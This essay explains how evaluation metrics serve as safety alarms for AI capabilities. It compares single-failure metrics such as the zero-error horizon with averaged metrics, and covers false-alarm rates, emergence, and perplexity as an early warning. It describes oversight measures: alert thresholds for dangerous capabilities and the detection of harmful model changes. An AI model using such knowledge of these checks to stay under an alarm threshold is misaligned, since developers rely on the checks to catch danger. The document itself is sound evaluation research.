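# Sensitive and stable metrics as safety alarms in AI evaluation

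## What an evaluation alarm is, and the two kinds of metric behind it

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Evaluators assemble a set of tasks, run the model on each task once or several times, grade every attempt and combine the grades into a number called the metric. The tasks might be multiplication problems, software bugs or customer-service requests, and the grade is often pass or fail. Developers use the results to compare models, to judge whether a product works, and to find out whether a new model, or a new version of an old one, has become unsafe.

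An alarm is a metric together with a threshold, which marks the value that would be worrying, and an action the developer will take when the metric crosses it. Somebody has to choose the threshold and the action beforehand.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes such an alarm. It defines "Critical Capability Levels" as the minimum capabilities with which a model could, without safeguards, contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping someone carry out a cyberattack. Google runs "early warning evaluations" to judge how close a model is to these levels. An "alert threshold" is meant to show when the model might reach a level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses that threshold, Google studies how close the danger is and draws up a response plan, which in most cases means tighter protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model)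 and safeguards on its use. The alert threshold can take expert opinion into account as well as test results, and Google may respond by moving the threshold if it concludes that the model is still far from the critical level.

A false alarm occurs when an alarm sounds although nothing relevant to safety has changed. A miss occurs when a relevant change happens but no alarm sounds. An alarm can also be correct but late, and the detection delay is the time, or the number of tests, between the change and the alarm. To limit this delay, Google DeepMind (2024) committed to running its early warning evaluations often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. Google now adds that it may test more often, or adjust the alert thresholds, if models improve so fast that the safety margin is no longer adequate.

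Whether an alarm is false depends on what it was meant to detect. Google deliberately sets its alert threshold to trigger before a model reaches the critical level, so an alarm below that level is not necessarily false. It is false if an unchanged model crosses the threshold through a lucky run of attempts.

### Failing at what it should do, succeeding at what it should not

People want alarms for two purposes. A reliability alarm sounds when a model fails at something it should do, while a dangerous-capability alarm, such as Google's, sounds when it succeeds at something it should not be able to do.

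*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is the kind of test that a reliability alarm needs. An agent, meaning a language model that acts through software tools, handles requests from simulated customers of a shop or an airline and has to follow the company's written rules. After each conversation, a program checks that the company's database matches the one correct end state and that the agent gave the customer the information requested. An agent that changes the wrong order fails. The test becomes an alarm when, for example, an airline decides to withdraw its assistant whenever the score drops below 95%.

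A failure in a reliability test corresponds to a success in a dangerous-capability test. Each is the rare, unwelcome outcome, and the same arithmetic describes both, so an argument about alarms that holds for one kind of test usually holds for the other if you swap "success" and "failure". The arithmetic does not measure severity, so a botched refund and a working cyberattack count the same despite their very different consequences.

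### Averages, and metrics that turn on one event

An averaged metric combines many trials or items into a mean or a fitted value. Examples are accuracy, the share of tasks a model gets right, and log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word) of a text it has not seen. A single-event metric is one whose value a single failure or success can determine, such as whether a model solved a task at least once, or the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model solves every instance.

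The mathematics is short. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on every attempt, and the attempts are independent of one another. After n attempts the observed mean will lie near p, with a standard error (the typical size of the gap) of

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

Four times as many attempts halve the error. Two other quantities describe what happens over a run of k attempts:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts;
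- pass^k = p^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed.

Researchers adopted pass@k for code generation, where, as Yao and colleagues explain, unit tests can verify a solution, so finding one working program among k attempts is useful. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for customer service, where an agent gets no second chance. Swapping success and failure, so that p becomes 1 − p, turns pass^k into the probability that every attempt fails, which is one minus pass@k. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that the same swap converts the sampling variance of one metric into that of the other.

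With k = 30, a change of a single percentage point in the underlying rate looks like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at a dangerous task (the mean) | 1% | 2% | up 1 point |
| pass@30 at that task | 26% | 45% | up 19 points |
| Success rate at a required task (the mean) | 99% | 98% | down 1 point |
| pass^30 at that task | 74% | 55% | down 19 points |

Evaluators estimate these probabilities from n attempts, of which c succeeded. The standard estimate of pass@k is the share of all possible groups of k attempts, drawn from the n, that contain at least one success. If one round of 300 attempts has no successes and the next has one, the estimated mean rises by 1/300, or a third of a percentage point, while the estimate of pass@30 rises by 30/300, or ten percentage points. With only 30 attempts per round, one success raises the estimate of pass@30 from 0 to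 100%. So pass@k is a single-event metric in the strict sense when n is close to k, and it behaves more like an average as n grows.

Some evaluators report all three numbers. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives pass@3 as a measure of capability, pass@1 (the plain mean) as the expected result of a single run, and pass^3 as a measure of reliability. Scores drop by a factor of two to three between pass@3 and pass^3, so the choice of metric matters a lot even at k = 3. Reporting all three is not the norm. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) criticize many papers for giving only pass@1, too often from a single run, and for rarely stating how many runs they used.

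The notation is also easy to confuse. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites τ-bench as finding that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 61% on pass@1 and 25% on "pass@8". The 25% is pass^8, since pass@8 requires only one success in eight attempts and so cannot be lower than pass@1.

The simple formula p^k can fail for an average over tasks that differ in difficulty. If GPT-4o had a 61% chance on every retail task in τ-bench, its pass^8 would be 0.61^8, or about 2%, but Yao and colleagues measured roughly 25%. An agent that nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others can have a middling average and still repeat its successes. Evaluators therefore have to compute pass^k for each task and then average the results. The formula also assumes that runs are independent, and Khanal and colleagues report systematic departures from p^k in a study of ten models and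 23,392 runs. The worked examples in this field, including the table above, are best read as describing one task with independent runs.

Differences between tasks also complicate the standard error of the mean. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks of varying difficulty with 20 attempts at each. Treating the 400 attempts as one pool gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but including the uncertainty from sampling only 20 tasks raised it to 7.3 points. The right standard error for an alarm depends on the claim it supports. An evaluator who wants to know how a model does on customer requests in general needs the larger one, and repeating the same 20 tasks won't remove the uncertainty from task sampling. A developer comparing last month's version with this month's on identical tasks needs to count only the noise from repeated attempts, about 2 points in the simulation, because the comparison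 concerns only those tasks.

### Responsiveness is not detection power

"Sensitivity" can mean responsiveness or detection power, and writers disagree about alarms partly because they use the word differently. Responsiveness is how far a metric's value moves when one outcome changes. Detection power is the probability that an alarm sounds after a real change, at a stated false-alarm rate.

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, argues that an alarm for safety issues should be highly sensitive to failures, and that accuracy and similar metrics are too stable for this purpose. Sato is describing responsiveness, which does not guarantee detection power, because a metric that jumps at a single outcome will also jump when the model is the same as before. Sato treats stability, which is how little a metric varies when the model has not changed in any way that matters, as a drawback,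 but it is half of what detection power requires.

In the dangerous-task example, a tester might have 30 attempts to find out whether the success rate has risen from 1% to 2%. An alarm that sounds at any success will sound in 26% of test rounds if the rate is still 1% (false alarms) and in 45% if it has risen to 2% (detection power). Requiring at least two successes cuts false alarms to about 4% of rounds, but it also cuts detection power to 12%.

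Reporting the same 30 attempts as pass@30 instead of a mean does not change any of this, because "at least one success" and "a mean above zero" are the same event. The pass@30 estimate moves much further than the mean, but it is also noisier. Its standard deviation at the old rate is 44 points, against a real shift of 19, while the mean has a standard error of 1.8 points against a real shift of 1. The mean therefore shifts slightly more relative to its noise, which makes it the slightly better metric here.

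More attempts help only if the alarm depends on how many succeed. In 3,000 attempts, at least one success is practically certain whether the success rate is 1% or 2%, so an alarm that sounds at any success would sound at both rates. An alarm that sounds when the mean success rate reaches 1.5% would detect a rise from 1% to 2% about 98% of the time, with false alarms in fewer than 1% of rounds.

If the unchanged model cannot do the task at all, however, chance produces no false alarms, and the any-success alarm still has 45% power to detect a new rate of 2% after only 30 attempts. It is also faster, because the tester can stop at the first success, which takes 50 attempts on average at a rate of 2%. If the starting rate were 1%, the same rule would produce a false alarm after 100 attempts on average, only twice as many as it needs to detect the new rate. Much of the disagreement about single-event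 alarms is therefore about how close to zero the starting rate is.

Milletarì and Kundu also report a case from real data where the less responsive metric had greater power. They compared the original version of Qwen-3.8-27b, an openly available language model, with a version trained further with rewards for success, using roughly 500 business tasks. The mean success rate rose in all five areas of business, by 4 points in retail and by 14.5 in banking support, with standard errors of about one point. The difference on pass@5 and pass@20 was too small to distinguish from zero. They interpret this to mean that the extra training made the model more consistent at tasks it could already solve but enabled it to solve few new ones.

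This was an improvement in useful work, and nobody had set an alarm on it. If the tasks had been dangerous, an alarm on pass@20 would probably have missed the change, even though it was plain in the mean. A task that a model solves half the time already has a pass@20 above 99.99%, so further improvement barely raises it. Pass@k responds only to changes in success rates near zero, and pass^k only to changes in rates near 100%.

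## The case for sounding the alarm on a single failure

In January 2026, Sato proposed the zero-error horizon (ZEH), which applies the all-or-nothing rule of pass^k to a family of different problems ordered from small to large. He recommends it for safety alarms because a single failure can change it a lot.

### Measuring the horizon

To measure ZEH, a tester first fixes the model, the type of problem, the wording of the prompt and a definition of size. For multiplication, Sato defines the size of a × b as the larger of the two numbers. Let T_n be the set of all problems of size n or smaller, and C the set of problems the model answers correctly. Then

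ZEH = max{ n : T_n ⊆ C },

which is the largest n for which every problem in T_n also belongs to C. The tester runs every problem of size 1, then every problem of size 2, and so on, and stops at the first size with a wrong answer. If that happens at size n, ZEH is n − 1. Sato calls the failed problem the "ZEH limiter". He also assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the token it rates most probable, so the same question should always get the same answer.

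He ran the test on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, with four kinds of problem:

| Task | Size | ZEH | Limiter | Correct answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Larger factor | 126 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
| Parity (0 if a string has an even number of 1s, 1 if odd) | Length of the string | 4 | 11000 | 0 | 1 |
| Balanced parentheses | Length of the string | 10 | A string of 11 parentheses | No | Yes |
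| Graph coloring (fewest colors that keep linked nodes different) | Number of nodes | 4 | Five nodes with links 1–2, 1–4, 1–5 and 2–3 | 2 | 3 |

A horizon of 126 means GPT-5.2 got all 15,876 multiplications up to 126 × 126 right. The other three horizons are much shorter, and their limiters look easy. For example, a string of 11 parentheses can't balance because 11 is odd.

The same model family has high average scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* lists 100% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 92.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The comparison is not quite fair, because those scores belong to GPT-5.2 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, while Sato's multiplication prompt asked for the integer alone. Sato also gave GPT-5.2 Thinking the parentheses problem through the web interface, and the model still often called the string balanced. He does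 not report testing it on 127 × 82.

### Why one failure might be enough

Sato argues in one short paragraph that ZEH's strong reaction to a single error is an advantage in an alarm, though he concedes that it makes ZEH less stable than accuracy. Suppose a model has a ZEH of 100, and a slightly altered version makes a single error, on a problem of size 10. The altered version's ZEH drops to 9, while accuracy over the 10,000 multiplications up to 100 × 100 falls only from 100% to 99.99%.

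This argument rests on responsiveness rather than detection power. Sato does not spell out a stronger one. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, and it has answered every problem up to size 100 correctly, chance cannot produce an error in that range. A new error there means that something has changed, whether in the model's weights, the prompt or the software that runs it. Because the starting failure rate is exactly zero, an alarm can safely sound at the first failure. Programmers use the same reasoning when they rerun old tests after each edit and stop if one newly fails.

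Testing every problem also ensures that the error triggers the alarm. If the altered version fails only one of 10,000 problems, a random sample of 1,000 has a 10% chance of including that problem.

These advantages don't depend on the formula for ZEH, though. A tester who ran all 10,000 problems and set an alarm for any accuracy below 100% would catch the same error. ZEH adds an ordering, so a failure on a small problem counts for more than a failure on a large one. This is useful when a model already makes mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B, an openly available model with 72 billion parameters, makes errors on 141 of the 9,801 multiplications up to 99 × 99, and its ZEH is 42. One more error at size 10 would leave its accuracy at 98.6% but cut its ZEH to 9.

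The ordering also creates a blind spot. If Qwen2.5-72B started failing all 8,037 multiplications in that range that involve a number above 42, its accuracy would drop to 18%, but its ZEH would still be 42.

### Evidence, range and saturation

Sato has three other arguments for ZEH, which concern measurement in general as much as alarms.

One advantage is that anyone can check the limiter. Sato prints the commands for testing GPT-5.2 on 127 × 82 and two of the other limiters, so a skeptical reader can run them. Because the result depends on one answer, the tester can also inspect that answer for a grading mistake. The answer may also show what went wrong. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model in the family, answers 2 for 1 × 1, perhaps because it confuses multiplication with addition. The 32-billion-parameter version first fails at 34 × 29 and is off by exactly 20, the sort of slip a person makes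 when carrying digits. However, a limiter only proves that ZEH is no higher than the reported value. To check that GPT-5.2's ZEH is no lower, the reader would have to repeat all 15,876 multiplications.

Sato also objects that accuracy depends on a range that the evaluator picks. A researcher who has compressed a 72-billion-parameter model into one with 7 billion could report accuracy on numbers up to 20 or 50, where the two models look similar, and leave out the results for numbers up to 99, where the small model makes far more errors. The models' horizons, 22 and 42, don't depend on a chosen range. This is a good objection to accuracy, but the evaluator still decides what "size" means, and that choice partly determines how dramatic a drop looks. If size were the number of digits in the larger factor, GPT-5.2's horizon for multiplication would be 2, and Sato's altered model, which falls from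 100 to 9 because of one error at size 10, would fall from 2 to 1.

The remaining argument is that fixed benchmarks saturate, meaning that their scores no longer separate models once the models solve nearly everything. ZEH has no upper limit unless the model can call a calculator, a case Sato sets aside. But scores near the ceiling can still distinguish models if testers measure them precisely enough. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates very low failure rates by importance sampling, which means drawing more of the questions that are likely to cause failures and then reweighting the results to match the original mix. On one template for school mathematics questions, two models whose accuracy would round to 100% had estimated failure rates of 0.025% (gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI) and 0.061% (Qwen2.5-Math-7B).

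### What Sato's own measurements show

Sato does not measure ZEH's false-alarm rate or its power to detect a harmful change. That would require some model versions known to be harmlessly different and others known to be worse. He does report two relevant sets of measurements on the Qwen2.5 family. He compares ZEH with accuracy on all multiplications up to 99 × 99, and he measures ZEH again with four more prompts that ask for the same product in different words.

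| Model | Accuracy | ZEH, original prompt | Lowest ZEH, five prompts | Highest ZEH, five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 55.0% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75.9% | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 79.3% | 15 | 9 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.2% | 22 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.1% | 26 | 26 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.6% | 33 | 33 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 98.6% | 42 | 40 | 45 |

The best evidence for ZEH is the comparison between the 32B and 72B models. They have almost the same accuracy, with 140 and 141 errors, but their horizons are 33 and 42. The 72B model also has the longer horizon with three of the other four prompts. So the difference in horizon is probably real, and it reflects where the errors occur, which accuracy doesn't measure.

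The step from 1.5B to 3B is harder to interpret. The larger model makes 328 fewer errors, yet its ZEH is 15 instead of 20. The order is again the same with four of the five prompts, so the drop is unlikely to be due to the wording of one prompt. A developer who replaced the 1.5B model with the 3B model would set off a ZEH alarm even though accuracy improved. The alarm would be correct for someone who only multiplies numbers up to 20, because the 3B model has at least one fault in that range that the 1.5B model lacked, but it would be a false alarm for someone who needs the whole range up to 99, where the 3B model is better.

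Sato suggests that ZEH grows slowly among the small models because they have memorized many products without learning a method, which leaves gaps scattered at random, some of them on small numbers. Larger models seem to calculate, so their errors gather among the harder problems. This is plausible, and there is some evidence for it. The share of errors that miss by a multiple of ten, up to 100, rises from 58% in the smallest model to 90% in the largest. But if the gaps are random, luck strongly affects where the first one falls, and therefore ZEH.

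The prompt measurements are the closest thing in the paper to a test for false alarms, because the model stays the same and only the wording changes. The 14B model's ZEH is 26 with the original prompt and 31, 41, 41 and 43 with the other four. Rewording can also reverse the ranking of the models. With a prompt that tells the model it is a calculator, the 32B model scores 46, the 14B model 41 and the 72B model 40. The seven models have ten pairs of prompts each, or 70 in total. In 24 of these pairs, the two ZEH values differ by at least five, the size of the drop from the 1.5B to the 3B model.

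A developer who always uses the same prompt to measure ZEH can prevent changes in wording from setting off the alarm. But users phrase their questions differently, and a horizon that is 26 or 43 for the same model, depending on the wording, is a poor guide to what they can safely ask. A harmless update to a model could also shift the first error as easily as a harmless change of wording does, but Sato did not test any updates, so his results don't show whether this happens.

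### Taking the lowest of several prompts

Sato knows that ZEH depends on the prompt. He treats it as a rule of thumb that gives fairly high confidence in results below the horizon but does not guarantee them. He notes that the 3B model, which has a ZEH of 15, fails at size 13 with the calculator prompt. For more safety-critical uses, he advises testers to try several prompts and adopt the lowest ZEH.

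This is sensible if the goal is to set a cautious limit on what to entrust to a model. It also ranks the models in a more orderly way, because the lowest value rises with each step up in size, except from the 1.5B model, which scores 10, to the 3B model, which scores 9.

An alarm based on the lowest value across the prompts is more vulnerable to stray errors, because a single error under any prompt can lower that value. Suppose a harmless update has a 5% chance of causing a stray error below the horizon under any given prompt. With five prompts, the probability of at least one stray error is 23% if the chances are independent. In practice the prompts will share some errors, so the increase will be smaller.

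The lowest value also depends on how many prompts the tester tries, since adding a prompt can lower it but never raise it. Without the original prompt, the 14B model's lowest value would have been 31 rather than 26. Without the "What is the product of" prompt, the 1.5B model's would have been 14 rather than 10. A developer would have to fix the list of prompts in advance and keep using it, because adding prompts could make a model look worse even if its performance hadn't changed.

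A metric can be strict about wording without letting one error decide the whole result. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) scores a model by the share of questions it answers correctly under every rephrasing. If the model gets one rephrasing wrong, it loses credit for that question only.

### Cost and chance

Exhaustive testing up to size n takes n² multiplications, so doubling the horizon quadruples the number of tests. The number grows much faster for strings, because each extra character doubles the possibilities. A parity horizon of 4 requires only 30 correct answers, while a horizon of 30 would require more than two billion. Sato developed several ways to speed up the calculation, which together make it up to about ten times faster on the smaller Qwen models. For strings, a tenfold speedup extends the feasible horizon by about three characters. He accepts that the number of tests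 will explode as models improve, and suggests that a real solution will need mathematical or formal methods.

A developer who only wants to know whether a new version has got worse can rerun the tests up to the old horizon and stop there, which takes less work than a full measurement. But many of the tasks people worry about can't be listed exhaustively by size. No one could list all customer requests up to size 10, and a cyberattack has no natural size. Sato responds that arithmetic and similar tasks are building blocks of larger ones, so an error in a multiplication can spoil a longer chain of reasoning. This gives a developer a reason to watch the small tasks, but Sato does not measure how often a short horizon on them leads to failures on the large ones.

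The other limitation is more damaging to the argument for an alarm, which assumes that the same question always gets the same answer. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested how far 205 models can count identical items, and asked each to decode greedily by setting its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. GPT-5.2 and 26 other OpenAI models rejected the setting. If Sato's requests to GPT-5.2 also ran without it, the answers behind his figure of 126 could be different if he ran the test again.

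Setting the temperature to zero may not help either. Dai and Fan tested ten models five times each around the length where they began to miscount. The only one with its temperature fixed at zero, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was no more consistent from run to run than the others. They conclude that the setting does not make a model deterministic when a company serves it over the internet.

Without determinism, C is no longer a fixed set and ZEH varies by chance even if the model is unchanged, so a new error below the horizon doesn't prove that anything has changed. The strong version of the argument therefore applies best to open models that a developer runs on its own machines, and even there it needs some care. Sato found that his faster code changed fewer than 1% of individual results through rounding differences, though the ZEH values stayed the same. He warns that safety-critical users should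 make sure the calculations match in testing and actual use.

### Waiting for consistent failure

An alternative is to keep looking for a size limit but ignore isolated mistakes. The first version of *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) proposed such a metric, called Stable Counting Capacity. The tester shows the model a row of identical letters and asks how many there are. The tester tries 16 random lengths within 20% of a central value, starting with lengths around 32. If the average error is less than 5% of the central value, the model passes and the tester moves on to longer rows. After the first failure, the tester narrows down the limit between that length and the last one the model passed.

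The metric tolerates small errors better than large ones. Around a length of 100, a model could miss all 16 answers by four and still pass. But if it got 15 exactly right and answered 200 when the true number was 100, its average error would be 6.25% and it would fail. Dai and Fan observed that models that lose count tend to jump to numbers like 500 or 1,000, so one wild guess can decide the result of a step.

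The revised study uses a different rule. The tester tries each length once, in ascending order, and marks each answer as exactly right or wrong. The counting capacity is the length that best separates shorter lengths, where the model is right more than half the time, from longer ones, where it is wrong more than half the time. For GPT-5.2, the capacity is 113 items with reasoning off and 152 with it on.

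Dai and Fan reject the first wrong answer as a limit for two reasons. First, it depends on how densely the tester probes, because extra tests can only make the first failure appear earlier. This isn't a problem for ZEH on a deterministic model, since the tester runs every problem once and has no more tests to add. But if the answers vary, repeating the tests will also lower ZEH. Second, in 284 of their 296 measurements, the model gave an exact answer at some greater length after its first error, which they take as a sign that the first failure is typically an isolated slip. This figure slightly overstates their case, because a measurement needs only one later success to count among the 284, and a model that is losing count can still be right occasionally.

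The models' capacity is fairly stable. Five repeated tests of GPT-5.2 around its limit gave 153, 153, 152, 153 and 159, even though the five runs were all right or all wrong at only 39% of the lengths that all five tested. The limit is stable because it depends on many answers. Tests that start from short lengths vary more, and a single test can differ by 20 to 30% from the others for the same model.

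However, presentation still affects the result when the answers are pooled. One model in the study counts to 89 when commas separate the letters but only to 19 when section signs (§) do. Letting one failure decide the score therefore does not fully explain why ZEH depends on the prompt.

A softer threshold can still be fragile. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) tests how well models count dots in images, and sets the threshold for a model's range at 80% accuracy rather than 100%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has an estimated range of 150 dots, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 50 to 200 because the model's accuracy dips at one number of dots in the middle.

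A metric that registers only consistent failure misses the single failures Sato wants to catch. If a model suddenly fails to count ten letters but gets nearly everything else right up to 150, its measured capacity does not change. Dai and Fan chose the 50% rule partly so that a drop from 100% to 95% accuracy would not register as a limit. That is reasonable for measuring how far a model can count, but a hospital that had relied on perfect answers would want to know about the drop.

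## The case for averaged metrics

An averaged metric such as plain accuracy is attractive as an alarm because it would register a drop from 100% to 95%, and the hospital could calculate beforehand how many questions to ask to be fairly sure of noticing the drop. Defenders of averaged metrics also argue that all-or-nothing metrics can make gradual progress look sudden, and that a smooth metric can change before a model has done anything dangerous.

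### Choosing a false-alarm rate

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) complains that AI developers print the highest score in bold without always checking whether the lead is more than chance. Borrowing from other experimental sciences, he treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool, so the score estimates how the model would do on the whole pool. The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

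An alarm only has to detect drops in the score, so it can use a one-sided test. Suppose a developer sounds the alarm when a new version scores more than 1.645 standard errors below the old one, using the standard error of the difference. If nothing has changed, this will happen in 5% of tests. Moving the threshold to 2.33 standard errors cuts false alarms to 1%, and the developer can calculate how much detection power the test loses. But the rate applies to each test, so someone who tests weekly at 5% should expect two or three false alarms a year.

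When both versions answer the same questions, Miller recommends taking the difference on each question and then averaging. Two models tend to find the same questions hard, so much of the variation cancels out. The number of questions needed is

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here α is the false-alarm rate, β is the probability of a miss and δ is the smallest change worth detecting. The z terms convert the two probabilities into standard errors. ω² measures how much the true difference between the models varies from question to question, σ² is the noise in each model's answers to a given question, and K is the number of answers per question. Miller calculates that detecting a change of 3 points takes 969 questions, with 5% false alarms, 80% power, ω² = 1/9 and no answer noise. He derives the 1/9 from an example in which the two models' scores have a correlation of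 0.5, but that correlation gives 1/12, for which about 730 questions are enough. In another of his examples, the smallest change that a test of 198 questions can reliably detect is about 13 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

Much smaller changes are detectable when the two versions are nearly identical. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses the exact one-sided McNemar test to check whether modifying a model to run more efficiently has damaged it. The test counts only the questions that exactly one version gets right. If the modification was harmless, each of these questions is like a coin toss, as likely to be newly right as newly wrong. Suppose that out of 10,000 answers, 60 are newly wrong and 30 newly right, so accuracy has fallen by 0.3 points. A fair coin tossed 90 times would land heads at least 60 times only about 0.1% of the time. If 1,030 answers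 were newly wrong and 1,000 newly right, accuracy would have fallen by the same amount, but a fair coin tossed 2,030 times would land heads at least 1,030 times about a quarter of the time. The study reports that on current models the test can detect drops as small as 0.3%.

Fixing the false-alarm rate makes the McNemar test less sensitive to small changes. The test treats each changed answer as a coin toss, so the one new error Sato's altered model makes in 10,000 multiplications is too little evidence for an alarm. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test needs at least five newly wrong answers with none newly right, a result that a fair coin would produce 3% of the time. Sato's rule is still quicker for a model that always gives the same answers. The McNemar test is better for a developer who expects a harmless update to flip a few answers in both directions and wants to know whether more of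 them went wrong than right.

A stated false-alarm rate is accurate only if the assumptions behind it hold. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong at once. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the grouping. A tester who drew new passages each time and used the smaller figure to set an alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate would get false alarms in about 30% of tests. Comparing many models at once can also cause false alarms, because some gaps will look large by chance. When *evalci* (2026) corrected a public leaderboard for this, a third of the gaps between neighboring models were no longer statistically significant.

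Miller also advises against setting the temperature to zero, which Sato relies on. On a true/false test where the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, zero temperature turns every chance above 50% into a certain success and every chance below it into a certain failure. That removes the noise from repeated answers but triples the variance between questions, so the score is exactly as uncertain as if the tester had graded one random answer to each question. When the model answers without reasoning first, Miller prefers to score the probability it assigns to the correct answer, which removes two thirds of the variance in this example. An alarm based on these probabilities could also detect a model slipping from 95% to 55% on a question, which a zero-temperature test would miss because the answer would still be right.

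Single-event alarms can also have known false-alarm rates. The earlier figure of 26% for the any-success alarm was based on an assumed old success rate of exactly 1%. A real tester would first have to estimate that rate by averaging the results of repeated attempts. But averages can be misleading near zero. If no attempt succeeds, Miller's formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never succeed.

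### Jumps that come from the metric

Sudden jumps in ability are a good reason to doubt that an average can give advance warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody can predict it just by extending the trend from the smaller models. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across several sciences, notes that the 2022 paper listed 137 such abilities.

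A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric. Suppose the correct answer is 20 tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and the tester gives credit only if all 20 are right. If errors are independent, the chance of an exact match is p^20, the same formula as pass^20.

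| Accuracy per token | Exact match on 20 tokens |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

An increase from 90% to 95% in per-token accuracy can triple the exact-match score without any sudden change in the model. Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored addition problems to give partial credit for correct digits. Quanta Magazine reported that larger models got more and more of the digits right, and that the apparent leap in their ability to add became a gradual improvement.

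Besides producing a smoother graph, the smooth metric is better at detecting changes here because the tester grades each answer's 20 tokens separately instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong. If a model gets 80% of tokens right and its successor gets 85%, the difference in per-token accuracy over 100 answers from each is about four standard errors. The exact-match score rises from about one correct answer to four, which is only 1.2 standard errors and could easily be luck. In practice, one wrong token often leads to another, so the real advantage is smaller, for the same reason that DROP's questions carry less information than an equal number of independent questions would. Testers can get a similar benefit on longer tasks by giving partial credit, as the UK AI Security Institute does when it counts the steps of a simulated cyberattack that a model completes.

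A jump in the success rate can still have real consequences. If an attack works only when all 20 steps are right, raising per-step accuracy from 90% to 95% roughly triples the number of working attacks, and a potential victim cares about that number. Per-step accuracy is the better warning because it rises earlier, but it is a poor measure of the harm.

Later work found jumps that changing the metric doesn't remove. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared each model's loss (its log-perplexity on the training text) with its scores on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved steadily as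 the loss fell. On the other four (two collections of exam questions and two of mathematics problems), the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

Du and his colleagues then rescored the exams with a smooth metric, the probability that each model gave to the correct option. The flat stretch and the turn at 2.2 remained. A third metric, the Brier score, did improve before the turn. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. But it can improve without any learning. On four-option questions, a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random averages 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, even though both are guessing.

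*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes that a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump persists across different metrics, question subsets and prompts, and if researchers can find a mechanism behind it. The jump in the exam results persists across metrics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of small models, including word length, change abruptly at the same point. Schaeffer and his colleagues were right that a metric can create a jump, but it would be rash to assume that every dangerous ability will appear gradually if the metric is smooth enough.

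The choice of smooth score also matters. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) measures how well models predict the text of a correct solution, including for the English mathematics set on which Du's models were stuck at chance. This score remains informative when the models can solve hardly any problems, and it follows a single curve when plotted against their general loss. A tester could similarly measure the probability each new model assigns to a known working cyberattack, long before any model can write one. Some of the improvement in such a score may come from a better grasp of ordinary English or programming syntax rather than the hard part of the task, so it needs careful interpretation.

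### Perplexity as a shared early warning

OpenAI wants to go further and watch a single smooth metric for abilities in general. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, made the case on 22 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The metric is log-perplexity on unseen text:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens).

The sum runs over the N tokens of the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Pachocki measures it on a fixed part of OpenAI's own code, after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. He published these values:

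| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further major abilities, which he expects but cannot name |

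The probabilities are geometric means, and they assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

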